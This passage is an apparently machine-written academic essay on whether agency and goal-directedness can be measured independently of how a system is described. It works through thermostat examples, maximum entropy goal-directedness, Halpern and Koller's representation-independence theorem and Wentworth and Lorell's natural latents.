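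A learning system with two parts, a critic that predicts the reward of each action and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions, is a better example in support of Abel and colleagues. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, because the actor's goal is a high predicted reward and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction. A coarser model, with only the action, the resulting state and the reward, contains one agent. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate, so even the number of agents depends on which variables the model includes. But they reject a third model, which treats the critic as an agent but not the actor, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. Some frames are therefore mistaken, and experiments can show that they are.

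### Goals and adaptation

Any behaviour is consistent with some goal, even a robot's constant twitching. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with every behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. To separate meaningful goals from these trivial ones, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or goals that help us predict what the system will do.

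The argument for adaptivity relies on a theorem from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023). It states that we can describe any agent as switching between members of a set of agents that doesn't include it, and that there are infinitely many such sets. For example, a thermostat that heats below 20 degrees and is otherwise off switches between "always heat" and "never heat". Adding irrelevant rules to the set, such as "heat every third minute", gives further sets. If the temperature keeps crossing 20 degrees, the thermostat never stops switching, but in a room that stays colder than that, it settles on "always heat". Relative to a set that contains its own rule, the thermostat follows one rule forever and never adapts.

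The argument has a theorem of this kind only for adaptivity, but much of the disagreement about adaptivity is over what the word means. Everyone can agree that the thermostat heats at 18 degrees and not at 22, and still disagree about whether to call this adapting.

The step about goals seems the strongest of the four. Two people can agree about the boundary, the variables and every response the thermostat makes, and still attribute different goals to it. Experiments rule out some of these goals but usually leave many, and choosing the simplest makes the result depend on a reference machine again. But this shows only that we need some principle for choosing goals, not that the choice is arbitrary.

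The argument also doesn't show that the choice of frame matters for every system. It changes whether a system counts as an agent only if the system has all the properties under one acceptable frame and lacks at least one under another. Kenton and colleagues report that their method reliably classifies humans as agents, since people usually change what they do when they learn that their actions have different consequences. A thermostat is much closer to the borderline. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work.

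### Relative in the way that velocity is relative

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that this view makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system. Ohmura and colleagues similarly worry that if an account relies on an outside observer, its verdicts may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes.

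Kagan and colleagues instead propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems react to their inputs without memory, and Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules. Only Class III systems, whose rules change with their own activity, can be agents.

But this classification also needs a frame. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between on and off, in Class II. Their formula for Class I only scales the input and adds noise, but an on/off thermostat applies a threshold, which they give as an example of a Class II operation. They also say that a thermostat that adjusts its threshold stays in Class I. Suppose a thermostat lowers its threshold by half a degree whenever someone turns it down. We can treat the threshold as part of the thermostat's rule, in which case the rule changes with experience,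 as in Class III, or as a number in its memory that a fixed rule updates, as in Class II.

The best answer to their objection is that a quantity can be relative to a frame and still be objective. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres per hour on a train travelling at 100, the passenger's velocity is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both are facts about the passenger, and anyone who measures 8 relative to the train has made a mistake. Likewise, once we decide to leave out the designers, it is a fact about the thermostat that it doesn't adapt when someone replaces the heater.

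Velocity, however, has a rule for translating between frames, which agency so far lacks. We add 100 to go from the train's frame to the ground's and subtract 100 to go back. Differences in velocity stay the same under this rule. If another passenger is walking forward at 3, the difference between the two passengers' velocities is 2 in both frames. This is why we can treat 5 and 105 as two descriptions of the same motion.

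Agency has some partial rules of this kind. We can rewrite any policy that uses a shrunken image as one that takes the full image and shrinks it first, and its expected reward stays the same. But we can't always rewrite a full-image policy to use the shrunken image, because shrinking discards information. Kenton and colleagues also give a rule for omitted variables. If a model leaves out a decision, the variables that decision directly affects become the decisions, and if it leaves out a goal, the direct causes of that goal become the goals. This explains the thermometer table, but it also works in only one direction, because we can't tell from a model with just the thermometer and its correctness whether there was a blueprint.

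There seems to be no general rule for inferring the result of one test of meaningful goals from the result of another. If we know that a thermostat passes one test, we still have to examine the thermostat to find out whether it passes another. The analogy with velocity therefore supports the claim that a verdict is objective once we state the frame, but not yet the claim that verdicts in different frames describe a single property.

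### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure that MacDermott and colleagues applied to the mouse and the cheese, quantifies how much attributing goals helps with prediction.

The calculation starts with a candidate utility function U. For each expected utility that some policy can achieve, we find the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single decision, this policy chooses action d with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d). A β of zero means choosing at random, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. We then use whichever β best predicts the system's behaviour. If there are n actions, the score is

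the average of log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/n).

With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. It is zero if the goal predicts no better than a random guess.

Suppose again that the room is at 18 or 20 degrees equally often, and that heating adds 2 degrees. One thermostat has a good sensor and heats only at 18, and another is stuck on "heat".

| Candidate goal | Working thermostat | Stuck thermostat |
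|---|---|---|
| Keep the room close to 20 degrees | 1 bit | 0 |
| Make the room as hot as possible | 0 | 1 bit |
| Do what this thermostat does at each temperature | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If the goal is to keep the room close to 20, the stuck thermostat is right half the time, so the best prediction is a coin toss and the score is zero. The measure therefore distinguishes a working thermostat from a broken one once we specify the goal. In the last row, the goal can depend on the thermostat's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, so they recommend choosing target variables that exclude the actions. For the same reason, they think it wouldn't be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs.

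The score also depends on how we list the actions, as it did with the mouse. In a cold room, a thermostat that always heats picks the better of two actions, which scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If we split "off" into three actions, by whether a light on the thermostat is red, green or blue, the same behaviour scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If we instead split "heat" into three equally good actions, it scores log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits.

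Splitting one action into several can reverse a ranking. A thermostat that heats the cold room only 85% of the time scores 0.39 bits with two actions, but 1.15 bits if we split "off" into three actions. It then ranks above a flawless thermostat for which we list only two actions.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and say that larger decision problems offer more opportunity to see such evidence. This is a reasonable defence if a random thermostat would choose evenly among the four actions. But if the colour of the light has nothing to do with the heating, a random thermostat would still heat half the time, and the evidence is still 1 bit. As with optimization power, we need to know what would happen by default. The measure does avoid Demski's difficulty of removing the agent from the baseline, because it replaces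 the variable marked as the decision with a random choice, but someone still has to mark that variable and list its values.

Rescaling the utilities leaves the score the same, as in the mouse example, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that shifting them does too. They also prove that the score is zero if the decision can't affect the utility, and that it can't exceed the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of actions. Splitting an action into several can change the score, as the example of the light on the thermostat shows.

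If we don't know the goal, we can specify only the target variables and take the highest score that any utility function over them achieves. Splitting the target's outcomes can't lower this score, because we can still use any utility function that ignores the split. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result about intermediate steps. For example, if a thermostat affects people's comfort only through the temperature, it is at least as goal-directed towards the temperature as towards comfort.

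Their experiments show how merging outcomes affects a score. They trained agents to reach a goal in a grid next to a cliff, and widened the goal from one square to up to four squares along each of two edges. The score for the stated goal fell as the goal became easier to reach. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed higher, because the agents headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicts that behavior better than the stated one.

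### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with cases meant to show a measure giving the wrong result. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, every path is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. A stone that can't move does as well as it can. And if a black hole pulls the mouse in whichever way it goes, the mouse looks as if it is pursuing black holes perfectly.

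The measure handles all three cases correctly. When every available action has the same expected utility, every policy achieves that utility, and the most random of them is the uniform policy. This policy predicts behaviour no better than a random guess, so the score is zero whatever the mouse or the stone does. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such a case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but only because none of them is goal-directed at all.

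The objection about the detail of goals is much better. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow. Similarly, a thermostat's goal might be to keep the room at 20 degrees always, or only when someone is home. If someone is always home, the two goals make the same predictions and get the same score. We could separate them by leaving the house empty for a day, but other goals would still be tied. The measure therefore can't identify a unique goal. However, everyone who compares the two goals on the same data will find the tie, so it isn't a matter of opinion.

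Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the calculation becomes intractable when two mice compete for the same cheese, because each mouse's best action depends on what the other will do. But being hard to compute does not make a quantity subjective. We can also hold the second mouse's policy fixed and score the first mouse against it, although the result then applies only to that policy.

Other researchers look for goals inside a system instead of in its behaviour. To test this approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the networks don't directly encode their goals, but the result is weak evidence for that. We could probably identify a network's task by running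 it on examples from both tasks, and its weights determine how it responds, so the weights likely contain the information that the classifiers failed to extract.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes only the relation between a system and the model we use for it. The thermostat table supports this, since the same thermostat scores 1 bit for one goal and 0 for another. But observers who choose the same goal and list of actions will get the same scores. They are also open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in appropriate settings.

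They would prefer to run realistic simulations with many agents and watch for signs of goal-directed behaviour, such as persistence. This could work better in complicated settings, but it still requires choosing a frame. A thermostat that brings the room back to 20 degrees an hour after someone opens a window looks persistent if the simulation runs all day, but not if the simulation stops after five minutes.

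## Which invariance requirements can be met together

The thermostat's goal-directedness score rose from 1 bit to 2 when we listed "off" as three actions, because the measure compares the thermostat with one that chooses each listed action with equal probability. A short proof shows that any rule that derives weights only from a list of possibilities has this problem.

Suppose a rule takes only a list of outcomes and gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. No such rule can meet both of two requirements. The first is that swapping the names of two outcomes makes no difference. The second is that if we split an outcome, the weights of its parts add up to its old weight. For example, a lamp is either on or off, so by the first requirement each outcome has a weight of 1/2. If we split "off" into "off and cold" and "off and warm", the first requirement gives each of the three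 outcomes a weight of 1/3, so "off" has a total weight of 2/3. By the second requirement, that total should still be 1/2.

The contradiction arises only if the rule takes just the list as input and returns a single number. If we also specify that two of the three entries are parts of "off", the rule can give weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but someone has to supply that grouping. A rule that returns a range can give the same answer for both lists, "somewhere between 0 and 1", but that answer isn't much use.

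A similar conflict arises without any weights. Schwarz discusses conditions for choosing between options when one knows nothing about how likely the states are. Suppose bet X pays a dollar if the lamp is on, and bet Y pays a dollar if it is off. By symmetry, they are equally good, and splitting "off" into "off and cold" and "off and warm" shouldn't change that. Bet Z pays a dollar only if the lamp is off and cold. After the split, X and Z differ only by a swap of two states, so they are equally good. So Y and Z are equally good, although Y pays whenever Z does and also when the lamp is off and warm. To keep both symmetry and invariance under splitting, we would have to give up a standard assumption about rational choice, such as the rule that makes Y better than Z.

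### Halpern and Koller's theorem

Using a more elaborate method to assign probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Halpern and Koller study inference procedures, which start from constraints on probabilities, such as "half of the birds fly", and select a set of the distributions that satisfy them. A conclusion follows if it is true in every selected distribution. Logical entailment selects all the distributions that satisfy the constraints, so only what the constraints imply follows. Maximum entropy selects only the most evenly spread ones.

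A representation shift translates each event in one description into an event in another, so that "not" and "or" keep their meaning. Halpern and Koller call the shift faithful if one event implies another after the translation exactly when it did before. Replacing "colourful" with "red or blue or green" is faithful, but translating both "tall" and "rich" as "tall" isn't, because it adds the claim that the two always go together. A procedure is representation independent if every faithful shift preserves its conclusions.

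They prove that if such a procedure is given only the set of possible states, it is essentially logical entailment. It can infer that an event is certain or impossible when this follows from the information given. Otherwise, the most it can infer is that the probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

To see why, suppose a procedure starts with no information and concludes that an object is colourful with a probability above 0.05. We can translate "colourful" as "red" or any of 19 other colours, all mutually exclusive. Each translation preserves the conclusion, so each colour has a probability above 0.05, and the total is more than 1. With enough colours, the same argument rules out any lower limit above 0. Applying it to "not colourful" rules out any upper limit below 1.

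Procedures that start from information about probabilities have slightly more freedom, but the examples are odd. Given that a probability is at least 1/4, one of Halpern and Koller's representation-independent procedures infers that it is at least 1/3. Otherwise, it infers only what follows logically.

Representation independence also conflicts with default independence, the practice of treating two things as independent when nothing connects them. Suppose we know only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, and we know nothing about a lamp. Let h be the probability of heads and t the probability that the lamp is on. If the two are independent, the probability that exactly one of "heads" and "on" is true is

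h(1 − t) + (1 − h)t,

which lies between h and 1 − h, and so between 1/3 and 2/3 whatever t is. But there is a faithful shift that leaves our knowledge of the coin alone and translates this event as "the coin lands in the first quarter of the table". Other shifts do the same for the other three quarters. Each quarter would then have a probability of at least 1/3, for a total of at least 4/3.

### Invariance under a chosen class of shifts

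Halpern and Koller conclude that we should require invariance only under shifts between reasonable descriptions. Their construction starts with one or more prior distributions for each description. When information arrives, it replaces each prior with the distribution closest to it in KL divergence that fits the information. They prove that this procedure is invariant under a faithful shift exactly when the priors match under that shift, so we need to check only the priors.

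Maximum entropy starts from the uniform prior, so it is invariant under changes of representation that split every state into the same number of parts. Recording a coin toss alongside both "on" and "off" leaves their probabilities unchanged, but splitting only "off" changes them. The same problem arises if we know only that half of birds fly. With "bird" and "flies" as the basic properties, there are four possible states and maximum entropy gives "bird" a probability of 1/2. With "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three, because a flying bird must be a bird, and the probability is 2/3. If we consider both descriptions reasonable, we have to choose priors that give "bird" the same probability in each.

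We can also begin with the conclusions we want to keep. To retain default independence, Halpern and Koller start from all the distributions in which separate subjects, such as colours and birds, are independent. The resulting procedure is invariant under shifts within a subject, such as replacing "colourful" with particular colours. It isn't invariant under every shift that mixes subjects, such as translating "red" as "sparrow", but few people would want to make such shifts.

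Jaeger instead derives the states from the information. He groups two states together if the information restricts only their total probability, then applies a rule such as maximum entropy to the groups, leaving unspecified how probability is divided within each group. Suppose there are four states, the first two have a total probability of at least 0.6, and the fourth is impossible. Ordinary maximum entropy gives the first three states 1/3 each, so the first two total 2/3. If those two are listed as a single state, ordinary maximum entropy gives that state 0.6. Jaeger's version gives a total of 0.6 under both descriptions. It also works when neither description refines the other, as long as both are translations of the same simpler one.

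The drawback is that the answer is often an interval. In this example, the first state can have any probability from 0 to 0.6. Jaeger's version of maximum entropy also keeps only a weaker form of default independence, and its answers can change abruptly when the constraints change slightly. It gives a probability of 1/2 for life on Mars if we learn that the probability is at most 0.999999, but the whole range from 0 to 1 if we learn that it is at most 1, which is no information. Jaeger defends this by arguing that even a weak restriction introduces "life on Mars" as a concept that the states have to include.

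We can also group equally liked outcomes for the gardener who ranks eight conditions of a garden. The second-best condition then scores 2 bits, however many weeds and rose colours we list. But suppose the gardener has a very slight preference among five rose colours, and only in the two best conditions. This tiny change in preferences lowers the score of the second-best condition with the colour they like least to 0.68 bits, the same as when we listed the colours separately.

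### When the theorems apply to a measure

These results are about inference procedures, so they apply to a measure only if we have to derive its weights from a description. We do this when we count outcomes to calculate optimization power, average over tasks with equal weights, or compare a thermostat's behavior with a random choice from its list of actions.

The dependence in the proof doesn't arise if we get the weights by observation, as in the experiment with the tidying robot, or take the highest value over all possible weights, as channel capacity does. Other choices, such as which rooms to observe, still affect the result, but that is a different kind of dependence.

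### What each requirement costs

Invariance under relabelling is the least demanding requirement, as long as everything we know about an outcome stays attached to it when its name changes. The economist Eric Maskin uses it in work on decisions under ignorance to express what ignorance means, since names can't matter to someone who knows nothing else about the states. Symmetry between states is much harder to defend once the agent knows anything more. Schwarz calls it absurd for an agent that has probabilities. For example, someone in a desert shouldn't be indifferent between a bet on rain and a bet on a dry day.

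Rescaling and shifting utilities should make no difference if utilities represent only choices between gambles. For optimization measures, Proposition 1 shows that only normalized expected utility meets this requirement and five others. But whether rescaling makes a difference also depends on the evidence. Skalse and colleagues consider people who compare two courses of events and make fewer mistakes when the difference in value is larger. In a standard model of such mistakes, people choose the better one 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 88% if it is 2, so doubling the utilities changes how often they choose it. Comparisons with mistakes can therefore reveal more about utilities than perfect comparisons, which reveal only the order.

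Skalse and colleagues also point out that anything we compute from an object inherits that object's invariances. For example, if we calculate a measure from optimal behaviour alone, changing the reward cannot affect the measure unless it changes optimal behaviour. We can therefore choose the invariances by deciding what the measure is about and ignoring changes that leave that object the same.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that shaping and positive rescaling are the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve optimal policies without further knowledge of the MDP. For example, if a robot gets an extra point for each step towards a door, it can collect points forever by stepping back and forth. With shaping and no discounting, each step away loses as many points as a step towards the door earns, so the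 robot gains nothing from a round trip.

We can therefore reasonably treat shaped rewards as expressing the same goal, but this undermines comparisons between states. If the best attainable values from two states are 10 and 8, and Φ is 5 at the first and 0 at the second, the shaped values are 5 and 8. The order reverses, although every agent would act as before. A ranking of states by average attainable value, such as POWER's, has the same weakness once we allow shaped rewards.

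Some equivalences between reward functions also hold in only one environment. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for A and 0 for B have the same average as rewards of 2 for each. If A becomes nine times as likely as B, the averages are 3.6 and 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that the average rewards of two functions equivalent in this way can differ by any amount wherever the probabilities change. An equivalence that is safe to assume when measuring behaviour in one environment may therefore be wrong for a measure that covers many.

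*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a general way to make a score invariant, which is to replace each reward function with the smallest one in its equivalence class before calculating the score. All members of a class then get the same score. But which member is smallest can depend on how we choose to measure the size of a reward function.

For refinement, Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses the colours of ravens. A common type of prior works as if we had already seen α ravens of each colour. After n ravens, all black, the probability that the next is black is

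(n + α)/(n + kα),

where k is the number of colours on the list. If α is 1 and we have seen three black ravens, the probability is 4/5 when we distinguish only black from non-black, and 2/3 when we distinguish black, white and coloured. After 100 black ravens, the two probabilities are 0.990 and 0.981, so data reduce the dependence. It disappears completely only if α is 0, because merging two colours adds their values of α, and 0 is the only number that equals its own double. But after a single black raven, the prior with an α of 0 makes it certain that the next one will be black, which Hutter calls unacceptably overconfident.

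Invariance under changes of coordinates is easier to achieve, at least for the parameters of a statistical model. Suppose we know nothing about how often a coin lands heads, and want the probability that its long-run frequency is below 1/4. A uniform distribution over the frequency gives 1/4, and a uniform distribution over its square root gives 1/2. A rule proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives more weight to values that data can more easily distinguish from nearby ones, gives 1/3 in both coordinates. But the rule needs a model of how the data arise, and the cube factory problem doesn't include one. The rule also isn't invariant under refinement. Before we see any ravens, it gives "black" a probability of 1/2 if the list has two colours and 1/3 if it has three.

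Exact invariance under a change of machine would remove an arbitrary choice from measures based on simplicity, but universal intelligence would then rank no agent above another. Hutter settles for approximate invariance, showing that weights based on program length change by at most a constant factor under any change of coordinates or grouping that a short program can perform. This is consistent with the proof about the lamp, because 1/2 and 2/3 differ only by a factor of 4/3. But the factor can be much larger, since Hutter counts a length of 100 as a reasonable constant, and 100 bits allow a factor of about 10³⁰.

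The table shows which of these requirements different sources of weights can meet.

| Source of weights | Relabelling | Splitting | New coordinates | Gives a single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Jeffreys's rule | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Program length | Up to a factor | Up to a factor | Up to a factor | Yes |
| Every possible distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
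| Observed frequencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only observed frequencies meet all four requirements, and they can do so because they use more than the description.

### Keeping what holds in every representation

Often there are no frequencies to observe, as with the weights of tasks in an intelligence test. The most cautious response is to accept only comparisons that hold under every weighting. In the earlier example with three agents and two tasks, this places C below A and B but leaves the order of A and B undecided. Tarsney's incomplete ranking of positions is another example of this approach.

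The cautious response works well when the representations don't differ too much. Hutter mentions that the statistician Peter Walley replaces the single prior for the ravens with a set of priors. Suppose the values of α for all the colours add up to 1, and we allow every way of dividing that total. After three black ravens, the probability that the next is black lies between 3/4 and 1. This range is useful, and it stays the same if we split a colour or list more of them. For universal intelligence, by contrast, the cautious response leaves no rankings to report.

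Choosing between actions without listing any states can require ignoring their intermediate consequences. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, by Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, assumes that we know only the set of possible consequences of each action, and shows that the criteria satisfying two natural axioms depend only on the best and worst consequences. Such criteria treat a plan whose consequences are worth 0, 9, 9.5 and 10 the same as one whose consequences are worth 0, 0.5, 1 and 10.

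### Arguing for one representation

If we can show that the two variants of task 2 are the same task, A ranks above B. Turner's reply that an agent's encodings fix its states is this kind of argument.

Halpern and Koller describe a difficulty for such arguments. Suppose two agents have different sensors and neither has observed anything yet. If their sensors determine their representations, they may reach different conclusions about the distance to a tree, and exchanging sensors would change those conclusions. This is a good objection to basing beliefs about the world on sensors, but it has less force against Turner, because an agent's sensors do limit the differences it can respond to.

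Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make a more general argument in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants a latent that accounts for all the dependence between the two parts and is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent, whichever one he uses, as long as his also accounts for all that dependence.

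Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent is natural, which requires two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent, the two parts are independent.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine the latent.

For two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium, temperature approximately meets both conditions. We can estimate it accurately from either region, and once we know it, the detailed state of one region gives almost no further information about the other.

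When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is short. Suppose we know the value of Bob's latent. The two parts are then independent, but by redundancy we can calculate Alice's latent from either one and always get the same answer. Independent quantities that are always equal can't vary, so Alice's latent is constant once we know Bob's. His latent therefore determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use the complete state of either part as his latent. A latent that is determined by each of these choices can be calculated from either part alone, so it meets the redundancy condition.

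The theorem also tolerates small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and repeats the process. The two batches usually give the same answer. The theorem implies that once we know the bias, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain about that answer, compared with 1 bit at the start.

Natural latents give a better basis for choosing a description than whether it seems natural. If two observers both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, which explains why different observers might converge on the same variable. Natural latents also handle some irrelevant detail well. For example, if we record a separate coin toss alongside each region of gas, temperature still meets both conditions for a natural latent.

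But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into two parts. Suppose a system has four bits, where the first two are copies of one random bit and the last two are copies of another.

| First part | Second part | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Bits 1 and 3 | Bits 2 and 4 | Both random bits |
| Bits 1, 3 and 4 | Bit 2 | The first random bit |
| Bits 1 and 2 | Bits 3 and 4 | A constant |

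The same system can have a latent of two bits, one bit or none, depending on how it is divided. The division also affects how much the theorem guarantees when the conditions hold only approximately. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two observations, because the error bound is much worse when each roll is a separate observation.

Natural latents also don't always exist. If two random bits agree three times in four, the only redundant quantity, meaning one that can be computed exactly from each bit without the other, is a constant. A constant doesn't account for the correlation between the bits, so it isn't a natural latent.

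Even when a natural latent exists, it determines only which states to group together. Temperature in degrees and its logarithm group them identically, so the theorem doesn't determine which one should have a uniform distribution. An agent may also care about something that isn't redundant, such as a password on a single slip of paper. Nobody can work out the password from the rest of the room, so it isn't part of any natural latent between the paper and the room. Natural latents are therefore a plausible source of states for describing a shared world, but a measure of power or optimization would still need weights for those states and a reason to ignore whatever the latents leave out.

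### Stating the representation or bounding its effect

If no argument favours one representation, we can make it an explicit input to the measure. The statement "A ranks above B when task 1 has a weight above 3/8" is true whatever anyone thinks of the two tasks. The conflict in the lamp proof also disappears, because 1/2 and 2/3 become answers about two different lists. However, scores are comparable only if they use the same input, and a developer can choose the tasks after seeing the results. Publishing the score for each task helps, because readers can then apply their own weights.

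The remaining response is to limit how much the result can change. If every reasonable list gives task 1 a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, A leads B by between 0.02 and 0.18. The invariance theorem gives this kind of limit, which is useful for sequence prediction.

For universal intelligence, the limit is far too loose. Even if two machines can each simulate the other with a 10-bit interpreter, switching machines can lower one agent's score by a factor of up to 1,024 and raise another's by as much. The theorem therefore guarantees that an agent keeps its lead only if its score is at least about a million times the other's. To get a useful limit, we have to exclude most machines, which again requires arguing that some representations are better than others.
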